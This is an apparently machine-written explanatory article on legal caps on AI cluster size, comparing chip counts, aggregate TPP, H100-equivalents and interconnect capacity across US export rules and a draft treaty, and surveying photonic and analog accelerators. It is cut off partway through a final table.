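# Limits on AI cluster size: counting chips, total computing power or interconnect capacity when each chip does far more

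## What does a cap on cluster size limit, and in what units can it be stated?

A cap on cluster size is a legal limit on how much AI hardware one actor may join together, either at all or without a licence or inspection. The hardware is accelerators, which are processors built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work of training and running neural networks. The usual reference is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a US rule of November 2026 requires an export licence for accelerators bound for any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at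 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty under which no unmonitored site could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s.

A cluster is a set of devices networked so that they can work on one training run. The devices are usually in one data centre, because communication takes longer over distance, but they can be in several. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to any computing power that works as a single system, however far apart its parts are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise treats thousands of high-end chips as one large-scale cluster even when they are spread across many locations.

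### Why training takes many accelerators

Two constraints force a large training run onto many chips, and the first is time. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites alongside its US counterpart. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a single one would need about 320 years to reach the threshold. In practice it would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation in their cost estimates. At that rate, the run would take one H100 about 640 years, or roughly 2,600 of them three months.

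The other constraint is memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine their behaviour. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2,000 gigabytes, the memory of 25 H100s. Training also needs memory for intermediate results.

Developers therefore spread one copy of the model over several chips and run many such copies, called replicas, on different portions of the data. At regular intervals the replicas must combine the corrections each has calculated, so that they all continue with the same weights. A warehouse of unconnected accelerators is not a cluster because it cannot carry this traffic. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle and utilisation falls.

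### Why regulators look at the cluster

Regulators worry mostly about the model a cluster produces. Limiting cluster size addresses that worry through three inferences. The hardware bounds how many operations a developer can perform in an acceptable time, the number of operations predicts how capable the model will be, and capability indicates risk. The first inference is the strongest, and it was also the reasoning behind a US export rule of January 2025, since rescinded. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) gives the rule's premise, that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips.

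The later steps, from training operations to a model's abilities and risks, are less predictable. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training operations increase, but its practical abilities grow less predictably and sometimes jump. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a benchmark of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Better algorithms also weaken the link between operations and abilities. Estimates cited in the article equate their contribution to doubling the training budget about every nine months. The article recommends using a threshold on training operations as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A limit on cluster size is one step further removed from the risk than such a threshold, and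 it also covers hardware that only serves finished models to users. Serving a model can eventually take far more operations than training it did.

Cluster size is an indirect measure, but it has practical advantages. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but Sastry and colleagues point out that thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power are hard to hide. The chips are also in place before the run begins. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that enforce rules on their own use, would also use size as an exemption, letting a cluster run freely if it is too small to do anything highly dangerous.

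### A rate and a total

Limits on AI computing come in two kinds that readers of policy documents often confuse, partly because both take the form of ten to some large power. One kind limits a total, the operations performed over a whole training run, which the literature writes as FLOP (floating-point operations) or OP. The other limits a rate, the operations that hardware can perform each second, written FLOP/s or OP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; the rate is then its speed. The EU's 10^25 is a total. The 10^20 in US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, was a rate, and it described a cluster. Time connects the two:

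total operations = aggregate peak rate × utilisation × duration of the run

A cap on cluster size limits how many operations a cluster can perform per second, so it makes a forbidden total slow to reach. How slow depends on the numbers chosen. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s deliver at most 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, so an unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size would need two years at full speed to reach the prohibited total, and four at 50% utilisation. This delay gives the prohibition solid support, and Scher and colleagues rely on it. But their draft also requires approval for any run above 10^22 operations, which the same 16 chips could reach in about two weeks at 50% utilisation, so the cluster limit does little to support the approval rule.

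Proposals can also set the same limit on total operations but different limits on processing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares treaty proposals, including two listed under the names Miotti and Aguirre. Both prohibit training above 10^27 operations, but one caps processing speed at 10^19 operations per second and the other at 10^20. An actor running at the cap would reach the prohibited total in a little over three years under the first and about four months under the second. An actor can eventually get around any rate cap by training for longer, or by splitting a run into parts that each stay under the limit. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends limits on clusters only when combined with some way of tracking total use over time.

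### Three units

A cap can limit the **number of devices**, where a device is whatever the rule counts as one accelerator. That may be a die (one piece of processed silicon), a package (the sealed part that holds one or more dies), a whole wafer or a circuit board, so two dies in one package may count as one device or two. An inspector can check this kind of cap by counting objects on a rack or entries in a sales ledger, without knowing anything about their performance. The count is a proxy for computing power, and it works only if everyone knows how much computing one device can do.

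**Aggregate throughput** is the sum of the peak operations per second of all devices in a cluster. It is closer than a chip count to what a regulator wants to know, but inspectors don't normally observe it directly. They count the chips, look up each model's rated speed and multiply. This estimate overstates the work the cluster could do in a real run, because utilisation is always below 100%.

An operation on 16-bit numbers is more work than one on 8-bit numbers, so a throughput limit has to say which it means. US export law handles this with a score called total processing performance, or TPP, defined in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*:

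TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, hence the factor of 2. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. For the H100 at 16 bits, 2 × MacTOPS is 989, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, so its TPP is the same apart from rounding. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

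A TPP score calculated from a chip's datasheet can be too high. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. In a footnote to another edition of the sheet, Nvidia (2024) explains that figures marked this way assume sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a matrix, and that they are half as high without it. TPP uses the lower figure, for dense matrices, so multiplying the printed number by 16 would give double the correct score.

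Aggregate TPP is the sum of these scores over a group of chips. The US rule of November 2026 sets its limit at 12 million, which equals about 758 H100s at 15,824 each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The same figure covers both because the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and TPP doesn't count memory. Scher and colleagues judge memory less important than speed, but their draft limits it separately, to the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s hold.

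The H100-equivalent expresses computing power as the number of H100s that would supply it. Scher and colleagues define one as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses dense 8-bit operations instead, and by that measure one of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100s. The two definitions agree for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but reached four times that speed at 8 bits would count as one H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed and two by 8-bit speed or TPP.

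**Interconnect capacity** is the total data rate of a set of links, where a link is one physical connection between two devices or between a device and a switch. It is a proxy for the ability of separate devices to work as one. The total means little unless it is clear which links it includes, because an H100 exchanges data with its nearest neighbours at up to 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, but with the rest of the data centre over a much slower network. Inspectors can see cables, ports and switches, and can look up their ratings.

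Sastry and colleagues list physical limits on chip-to-chip networking as one possible way to enforce a cap on computing power. Link speed can also help define where one cluster ends and the next begins, which a cap on chip count or total computing power requires. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if they run workloads together, or if the bandwidth between their host machines totals more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* similarly requires someone to verify that the small clusters it exempts have too little outgoing bandwidth to serve as parts of a larger one.

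### When the units stop agreeing

If all the chips are identical, the choice of unit hardly matters. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform 9.89 × 10^17 dense 16-bit operations per second, and it has an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million and 900 terabytes per second of NVLink capacity, summed across the chips. Doubling the number of chips doubles each of these figures. A legislator could therefore write the limit in any of these units, and an inspector could convert it into the others with a fixed multiplier.

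The multiplier that converts between units applies only to a particular chip. Suppose a new chip performs k times as many operations per second as the H100, with k = 10. Three caps that were each equivalent to 1,000 H100s when written would then allow different clusters.

| Cap | New devices allowed | Computing power allowed, compared with 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 devices | 1,000 | 10 times |
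| 9.89 × 10^17 operations per second | 100 | the same |
| 900 TB/s of link capacity, if the new device has the H100's links | 1,000 | 10 times |
| 900 TB/s of link capacity, if its links are also 10 times faster | 100 | the same |

Ordinary product cycles already raise computing power per chip, though by much less. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average chip rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents, so counting chips would have missed part of the growth in computing power.

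A regulator can keep up with drift of this size by revising a number now and then. Photonic accelerators, which calculate with light, and analog ones, which calculate with continuous quantities such as voltages, might change k by far more, possibly without changing the links in proportion. Determining what each unit would then still limit means working out how many devices and links the same training run would need on such hardware, how an inspector could measure each unit, how an owner could game it, and what a rule would have to include from the start for its limit to stay valid.

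## Which units do existing and proposed caps use?

Most numerical limits on groups of AI chips come from the United States, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs export controls. Few are strict caps. Most set a size above which an exporter needs a licence or an owner must file a report, and some apply to a country or a customer instead of a cluster. Since 2022 officials have used petaflops within a given volume, operations per second combined with network speed, and aggregate total processing performance (TPP). In early 2026 they also considered limits based on the number of chips, and in November they went back to aggregate TPP.

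### Counts of named chips

Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, one condition for a licence to sell chips to China is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed 50% of shipments of the same product to customers in the United States. This cap counts chips, but it compares each product only with itself, so nobody has to decide how many of one chip equal another. The allowance also depends on American demand, and it stops growing once American buyers move to a newer product.

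In March 2026 US officials discussed capping each Chinese company at 75,000 H200s. A draft export rule from the same month sorted exports into tiers, with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s, a newer Nvidia product. None of these numbers reappeared in the rule that BIS issued in November. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of that rule by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists only one new limit on an amount of computing power among the main changes, and that limit is in aggregate TPP. Officials could still limit how many H200s Chinese buyers get through the conditions of individual licences, without publishing a rule.

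Naming the product avoids the main weakness of a chip count. Every H200 has the same TPP, so 75,000 of them always amount to about 1.2 billion TPP, whatever Nvidia sells next. But such a limit does not count other accelerators the company owns, and it does not apply to a successor until officials set a new number for it.

A cap that names a product can still leave unclear what to count. Nvidia's GB300 is a module that combines one ordinary processor with two B300 graphics processors, each a package of two dies, but people in the industry also use the name loosely for the individual graphics processor. At 54,000 TPP per B300, the upper limit of a 1,000-GB300 tier would be 54 million TPP if the draft meant graphics processors and 108 million if it meant modules. The upper step of 200,000 would be 10.8 billion or 21.6 billion TPP.

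### Aggregate TPP for countries and companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set its main limits by country. Most countries could receive chips with a combined 790 million TPP through 2027. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* explains that the rule limits computing power to account for differences between chips. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told the paper that the allowance came to nearly 50,000 H100s. It would have covered about 21,900 of Nvidia's later B200s, at 36,000 TPP each.

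Small orders did not count towards the national totals. One recipient could take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted shipments from all exporters towards this limit, so a buyer couldn't stay under it by splitting an order among several sellers. Exporters had to notify BIS before making a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

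The rule set limits for the largest cloud companies as percentages of their own computing power. A company from the United States or a close ally could obtain a general authorisation to build abroad if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in that group of countries. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a customs-information site, the total was the aggregate TPP of all controlled chips belonging to the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, SIA fire back at US export restrictions on AI GPUs* also reports a limit of 7% for any single country outside the group. The choice of unit matters for percentages as much as for absolute limits, since a company might have old chips at home and new ones abroad. A quarter of its chips could then provide well over half of its computing power.

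Licence applicants had to add up the TPP of each integrated circuit in an order and report the sum for each country, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. They did not have to test the hardware. This method works as long as manufacturers publish a peak speed that officials accept.

Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the rule that set the caps would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States or closely allied countries, according to Hindustan Times' *White House unveils new AI chip sale limits amid industry opposition*. That aim concerns how much computing power a country accumulates, and TPP measures that more closely than a chip count would.

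Industry objected to the caps themselves rather than their unit, and the complaints would apply equally to a limit stated in chips. Nvidia called the rules "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), and accused the government of trying to rig the market. Companies and lawmakers warned that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for more consultation.

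A chip count caused confusion in the press before the rule came out. Bloomberg reported a cap of about 50,000 GPUs, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figure meant little without the GPU model, because Nvidia's Blackwell generation was far more powerful than the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The total TPP of 50,000 Blackwell B200s would be 1.8 billion, more than twice the allowance in the published rule.

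BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It removed most of the rule's text from the regulations in November 2026.

### Aggregate TPP for rented computing power

The document that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule also created the limit of 12 million aggregate TPP, in the export regulations (15 CFR 744.24). The limit took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which is binding while the agency collects comments. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, more than that limit to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

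The threshold applies to the computing power those companies can use, whatever the size of the data centre. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese customers and stay below it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders was more than twice as high, but covered purchases, whereas the new threshold covers access across linked facilities. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low".

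An older provision, based on a share of computing power, applies alongside the new threshold. BIS now reads an October 2023 rule as requiring a licence when one of these companies is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. A Chinese company that rents 60 of a small site's 100 chips exceeds this share but stays far below 12 million TPP. If it rents 10,000 H100s at a site with 100,000, it stays within the share but has 13 times the TPP allowed by the new threshold.

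The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new limit is meant to stop companies that can't buy the chips from getting around the restriction by renting them in third countries. The announcement does not explain why the limit is 12 million. Reusing TPP made sense because the aim is to treat renting like buying, and TPP already determines whether a chip needs an export licence.

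#### Linked data centers

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the facilities must do this as a unified whole. As the firms describe it, the definition depends on what the network lets the facilities do and sets no minimum data rate, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a fixed cutoff of 25 gigabits per second.

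A functional test of this kind doesn't go out of date when networks get faster, but it is harder to apply, because ordinary cloud companies balance workloads and copy data between sites that could never train a model together at reasonable speed. The firms also summarise the test differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes sites that share resources, balance workloads *or* replicate data, while the other two firms write "and". If one of the three is enough, two sites that only hold backup copies of each other's files might count as linked.

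#### What remains unclear

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule leaves unclear whether an operator must add up the computing power rented by separate customers. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre. Each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 14.2 million. The total matters if the concern is China's overall access to computing power, but if the concern is a single large training run, it matters only if the companies cooperate.

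Data centres that already serve such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 if they provide a "significant volume of compute power", a phrase that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say is undefined. WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. They also doubt that the law lets BIS regulate remote access this way, because the agency previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export and supported a bill to extend its powers. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, but it has not become law.

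The threshold limits a rate, so a customer with 757 H100s stays below it however long it rents them. At 50% utilisation, those chips would reach the treaty draft's prohibited total of 10^24 operations in about a month and the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about ten months.

The limit is also burdensome to track. If a foreign data centre lawfully imports its chips and later begins to provide more than the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer conclude that operators will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider keeping the hardware for restricted customers separate from the rest. They also list the threshold and the aggregation method as points to raise with BIS before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

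### Why the same threshold is 750 chips or 330

News reports converted the 12 million into very different numbers of chips. TechCrunch's 750 refers to the H100 or H200, while the US broadcaster VOA compared the limit to about 330 of Nvidia's "more advanced chips". Both figures are right because they count different chips. VOA did not name its chip, but it was almost certainly the B200, since 12 million divided by the B200's 36,000 is 333.

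National Law Review worked out how many units of several chips it takes to exceed the threshold.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The H100's score here is slightly above the 15,824 that follows from its 16-bit speed, because it is calculated from the rounded 8-bit figure, 1,979 × 8. Nvidia sells the newer chips in racks of 72, so a cluster of B200s exceeds the limit at the fifth rack and a cluster of B300s at the fourth.

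The table also shows that a limit in TPP adjusts to new hardware without an amendment. By contrast, a limit of 758 chips, written for the H100, would have let a customer rent 758 B300s, totaling 41 million TPP.

The adjustment is accurate only if the score reflects the work a chip will do. Nvidia rates the B300 and the B200 equally at 8 and 16 bits, where both score about 36,000. The B300 has a higher TPP because of its speed on 4-bit numbers, 13,500 trillion operations per second, which gives 54,000 when multiplied by 4. TPP uses the highest value, so a customer may rent 333 B200s but only 222 B300s. For a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers, the permitted B300s would do a third less work than the permitted B200s.

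### H100-equivalents in a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues allow an unmonitored cluster up to 16 H100-equivalents, which is far below any US threshold. That is about 253,000 TPP, or 1/47 of the limit in section 744.24. The cap is so low because it has to delay a prohibited run by years without any inspection.

An H100-equivalent is easier to picture than a TPP score, and its reference chip is fixed, so the limit does not rise when Nvidia releases a faster one. But the draft defines the unit both by 16-bit speed and by TPP. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows seven B300s by 16-bit speed but only four by TPP, because of the B300's 4-bit speed. An ordinary eight-chip server could therefore need to lose either one chip or four, depending on which definition applies.

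*How to Catch a GPU* lists far higher treaty caps under the names Miotti and Aguirre. These caps are set in plain operations per second and equal about 10,000 and 101,000 H100s at 16 bits.

### Speed combined with a network or a volume

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report any large computing cluster they acquired, along with its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department could write a better definition, the order applied to clusters whose machines were in a single data centre, were connected directly or through other machines by data-centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

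The network condition distinguished a cluster from a building that contains many computers, but it did little as a limit because large AI data centres routinely exceeded 100 gigabits per second. The effective limit was 10^20 operations per second. The order accepted integer or floating-point operations and didn't specify a bit length, so the threshold corresponded to about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, 51,000 at 8 bits, or 25,000 at 8 bits using the doubled figures that Nvidia publishes for sparse matrices.

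BIS proposed a permanent version in September 2024, with reports due every quarter. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but excluded sparsity, which removed one of the two ambiguities, though it still didn't specify a bit length. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so a company could not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and BIS never finalised the proposal.

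The oldest of these definitions, still in force, dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's export controls of October 2022, which the bureau revised in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can reach at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). A petaflop is 10^15 floating-point operations per second. Exporters need a licence for many items if they know the items will go into such a machine in China.

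The volume serves the same purpose as the network condition in the executive order, and an inspector can measure a room more easily than the traffic in its cables. A note in the regulations equates the volume to 6,400 square feet of floor covered with racks six and a half feet high, enough for 400 racks. Chips now fit so much computing power into a small space that the volume hardly matters. An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second on its matrix units, so about 1,500 of them reach 100 petaflops, and at four eight-chip servers to a rack they fill fewer than 50 racks.

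The definition's use of 64-bit precision is also out of date. Weather models and weapons simulations typically use 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. An accelerator built only for low-precision arithmetic, as photonic and analog ones are, could therefore train large models without adding to the petaflops this definition counts.

BIS has also used electricity as a measure. According to National Law Review, its May 2025 guidance advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Power use is easy to observe from outside, but each new generation of chips performs more operations with the same amount of power.

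None of these measures limits interconnect capacity on its own. They mention networks only to define which machines count as one cluster. The closest exception is the 2022 export controls' limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth, which applied to individual chips. The table gives each limit in H100s where possible.

| Measure | Limit | Size in H100s | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on chip sales to China | 50% of US shipments of the same product | varies | all shipments of a product to China and Macau | issued January 2026, in force |
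| Per-company ceiling for China | 75,000 H200s | 75,000 | each Chinese company | discussed March 2026, not in the November 2026 rule |
| Draft export tiers | 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s | 3,400 and 682,000, or double if modules count | exports, by tier | drafted March 2026, not in the November 2026 rule |
| AI Diffusion Rule, country allocation | 790 million TPP | 49,900 | most countries, through 2027 | issued January 2025, never enforced, rescinded November 2026 |
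| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | each recipient | as above |
| Section 744.24 | 12 million aggregate TPP | 758 | access for companies from China and other listed countries, at one data centre or several linked ones | in force since 19 November 2026, open for comment |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | each unmonitored cluster | proposed 2025 |
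| Treaty proposals by Miotti and Aguirre | 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second | 10,000 and 101,000 at 16 bits | processing speed | proposals |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 100 Gbit/s | 25,000 to 101,000 | reporting of clusters in one data centre | signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| BIS reporting proposal | 10^20 operations per second without sparsity, with networking above 300 Gbit/s | 51,000 to 101,000 | quarterly reporting of clusters | proposed September 2024, never final |
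| Supercomputer definition | 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet | 1,500 or 3,000 | exports for supercomputers in China and other listed countries | in force since October 2022 |

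## How much more work per device have photonic and analog accelerators shown?

A cap on chip count would limit total computing power far less if one new device did the work of ten or a hundred H100s. Nobody has yet published measurements of a general-purpose photonic or analog device that does this. The fastest one shown running standard neural networks, a photonic processor from the US company Lightmatter, performs about 7% as many operations per second as an H100, so its per-device factor k is about 0.07. Values of k far above 1 come from estimates for machines that nobody has built.

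### How light multiplies a matrix by a vector

To multiply a matrix of weights, W, by a vector of inputs, x, an accelerator calculates each output as a sum of products:

y₁ = W₁₁x₁ + W₁₂x₂ + … + W₁ₙxₙ

A photonic core multiplies numbers by passing light through partly transparent elements. A digital-to-analog converter turns each input into a voltage, which a modulator uses to set the brightness of a beam. The beam then passes through an element whose transparency represents the weight. If a beam at 0.5 of full brightness meets an element that lets 0.4 of the light through, it comes out at 0.2, the product of the two numbers. A photodetector adds the beams that reach it, so if a second beam comes out at 0.4, the reading is 0.6. An amplifier and an analog-to-digital converter turn this reading back into a digital number. Brightness can't be negative, so designs usually represent a weight as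 the difference between two light paths.

*A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to build the weights. A microring bank gives each input its own wavelength, and tiny ring-shaped waveguides tuned to those wavelengths divide the light between a positive and a negative output. A crossbar spreads every input over all the outputs and puts an adjustable absorber on each path. A mesh of Mach-Zehnder interferometers splits each beam in two, delays one half and recombines the halves, and the delay determines how much light leaves through each exit.

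The largest photonic chips so far, from Lightmatter and the Chinese company Lightelligence, are hybrids that receive inputs as light but add up the results electronically.

### How an analog memory array does it

An analog in-memory array computes with electric currents instead of light. Each memory cell sits where two wires cross, and its conductance represents a weight. By Ohm's law, the current through the cell is the product of its conductance and the voltage across it. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, which gives the sum. The weights stay where the calculation happens, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from a separate memory.

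IBM's HERMES Project Chip has 64 such arrays, each with 256 rows and 256 columns. According to *Kernel Approximation using Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024), the chip represents an 8-bit input by the length of a voltage pulse, so the total charge that flows represents the product. The cells contain a phase-change material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline. Each weight takes four cells, two for positive values and two for negative ones, and the chip holds about 4.2 million weights.

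### Why a bigger array should be so much faster

Light or current passes through all the cells of an array at once, so an array with N inputs and N outputs completes N² multiplications and about as many additions in a single step. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues therefore calculate its speed as:

operations per second = 2 × N² × steps per second

Lightelligence's chip has a 64 × 64 array that runs at up to 1 GHz, or one step per nanosecond, which gives 8.2 trillion operations per second (TOPS). IBM's chip takes about 130 nanoseconds per step but reaches 63 TOPS because it has a thousand times as many weights.

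The formula shows why large values of k look plausible in theory. A single 1,000 × 1,000 array at 10 GHz would reach 20,000 TOPS, about ten times the H100's 1,979 at 8 bits. It would also do more multiplications per converter than a small array. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* that the number of multiplications grows with N², while the number of converters and amplifiers at the edges grows only with N.

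However, optics limits both numbers in the formula, the input count and the signal rate. In a microring bank, each wavelength needs a slot about ten times as wide as the signal rate, and silicon rings typically have about 1 terahertz to share. The bank could therefore have 100 inputs at 1 GHz, which gives 20 TOPS, or 10 inputs at 10 GHz, which gives only 2 TOPS. In a crossbar with 100 inputs, one ten-thousandth of the light from an input reaches any one output. In an interferometer mesh with N inputs, each beam passes through N + 1 adjustable splitters, and a good splitter loses about 5% of the light. The total loss is about 97% at 64 inputs and 99.9% at 128. Stronger lasers can offset these losses only to a limited extent.

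### What the built devices achieved

In April 2025, Lightmatter and Lightelligence each described in *Nature* a photonic processor well beyond laboratory scale. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second for a package of six chips that uses 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. Four 128 × 128 arrays do the multiplications. The processor ran ResNet, which recognises images, BERT, which processes text, and a program that plays Atari games. At 16 bits, Nvidia's H100 is 15 times as fast and its B200 is 34 times as fast. The H100 also does more per watt, about 1.4 trillion operations per second against 0.8 trillion.

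Calling these operations 16-bit overstates their precision, because Lightmatter uses a format in which a whole block of numbers shares one scale factor, and the analog step works on simpler fixed-point numbers within the block. The processor also amplifies the analog result before conversion, which preserves small differences but can cut off the largest values. The results are still good enough for the tasks shown. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the processor reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on a standard image test, without retraining the model.

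Lightelligence's processor, PACE, is smaller and does a different job. Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*, report that it has more than 16,000 photonic components and a delay of 3 nanoseconds per calculation. Its precision averages 7.61 effective bits after accounting for noise. Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues (2026), in *Metadevices that compute*, list its efficiency as 2.38 TOPS per watt including the lasers. It draws about 3.4 watts, which gives about 8 TOPS, so matching one H100 at 8 bits would take about 240 of them.

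Liu and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, nevertheless report that PACE beats GPUs by a factor of about 100 on Ising problems, which involve finding the best setting of many two-way switches that influence each other. PACE solves them by repeating a small calculation in which each step needs the result of the last, so a short delay is decisive. Training processes many examples in parallel, so it depends much more on throughput, and PACE's throughput is low.

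Lightelligence released PACE in 2021. Its *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026) describes a successor from March 2025 called Tianshu, with a 128 × 128 array on a standard server card. At PACE's clock rate, an array of that size would perform about 33 TOPS, or 1.7% of an H100's throughput.

IBM's chip is the strongest of the analog memory chips. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) reports a peak of 63.1 TOPS at 9.76 TOPS per watt, or about 6.5 watts, and 16.1 TOPS in a mode that reads the arrays in four phases. Five other analog chips in the same comparison range from 0.03 to 16.6 TOPS. IBM's chip does over three times as much work per watt as an H100 at 8 bits, but its figure covers only the matrix multiplication, while the H100's covers the whole board, including memory. The chip is also less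 precise than its 8-bit inputs suggest. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, some of whom work at IBM, treat analog systems in their benchmarks as equivalent to digital ones with weights of about 4 bits.

Prototypes published in 2026 were slower than these. *LightIN*, a programmable photonic chip, reached 1.92 TOPS with a resolution of just over 6 bits. The processor built by Meyer and colleagues has nine inputs and three outputs and performs only 0.054 TOPS, but it is a complete system in a standard rack and takes networks directly from PyTorch, a common AI framework. It recognised handwritten digits with 98.1% accuracy but small colour photographs with 72.0%.

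None of the devices in the table trained a model. The speeds are peak figures, and the comparisons use the GPU's dense 16-bit speed for Lightmatter and its dense 8-bit speed for the others.

| Device | TOPS | Precision | Power | Task | k, with the H100 as 1 | Devices to match one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
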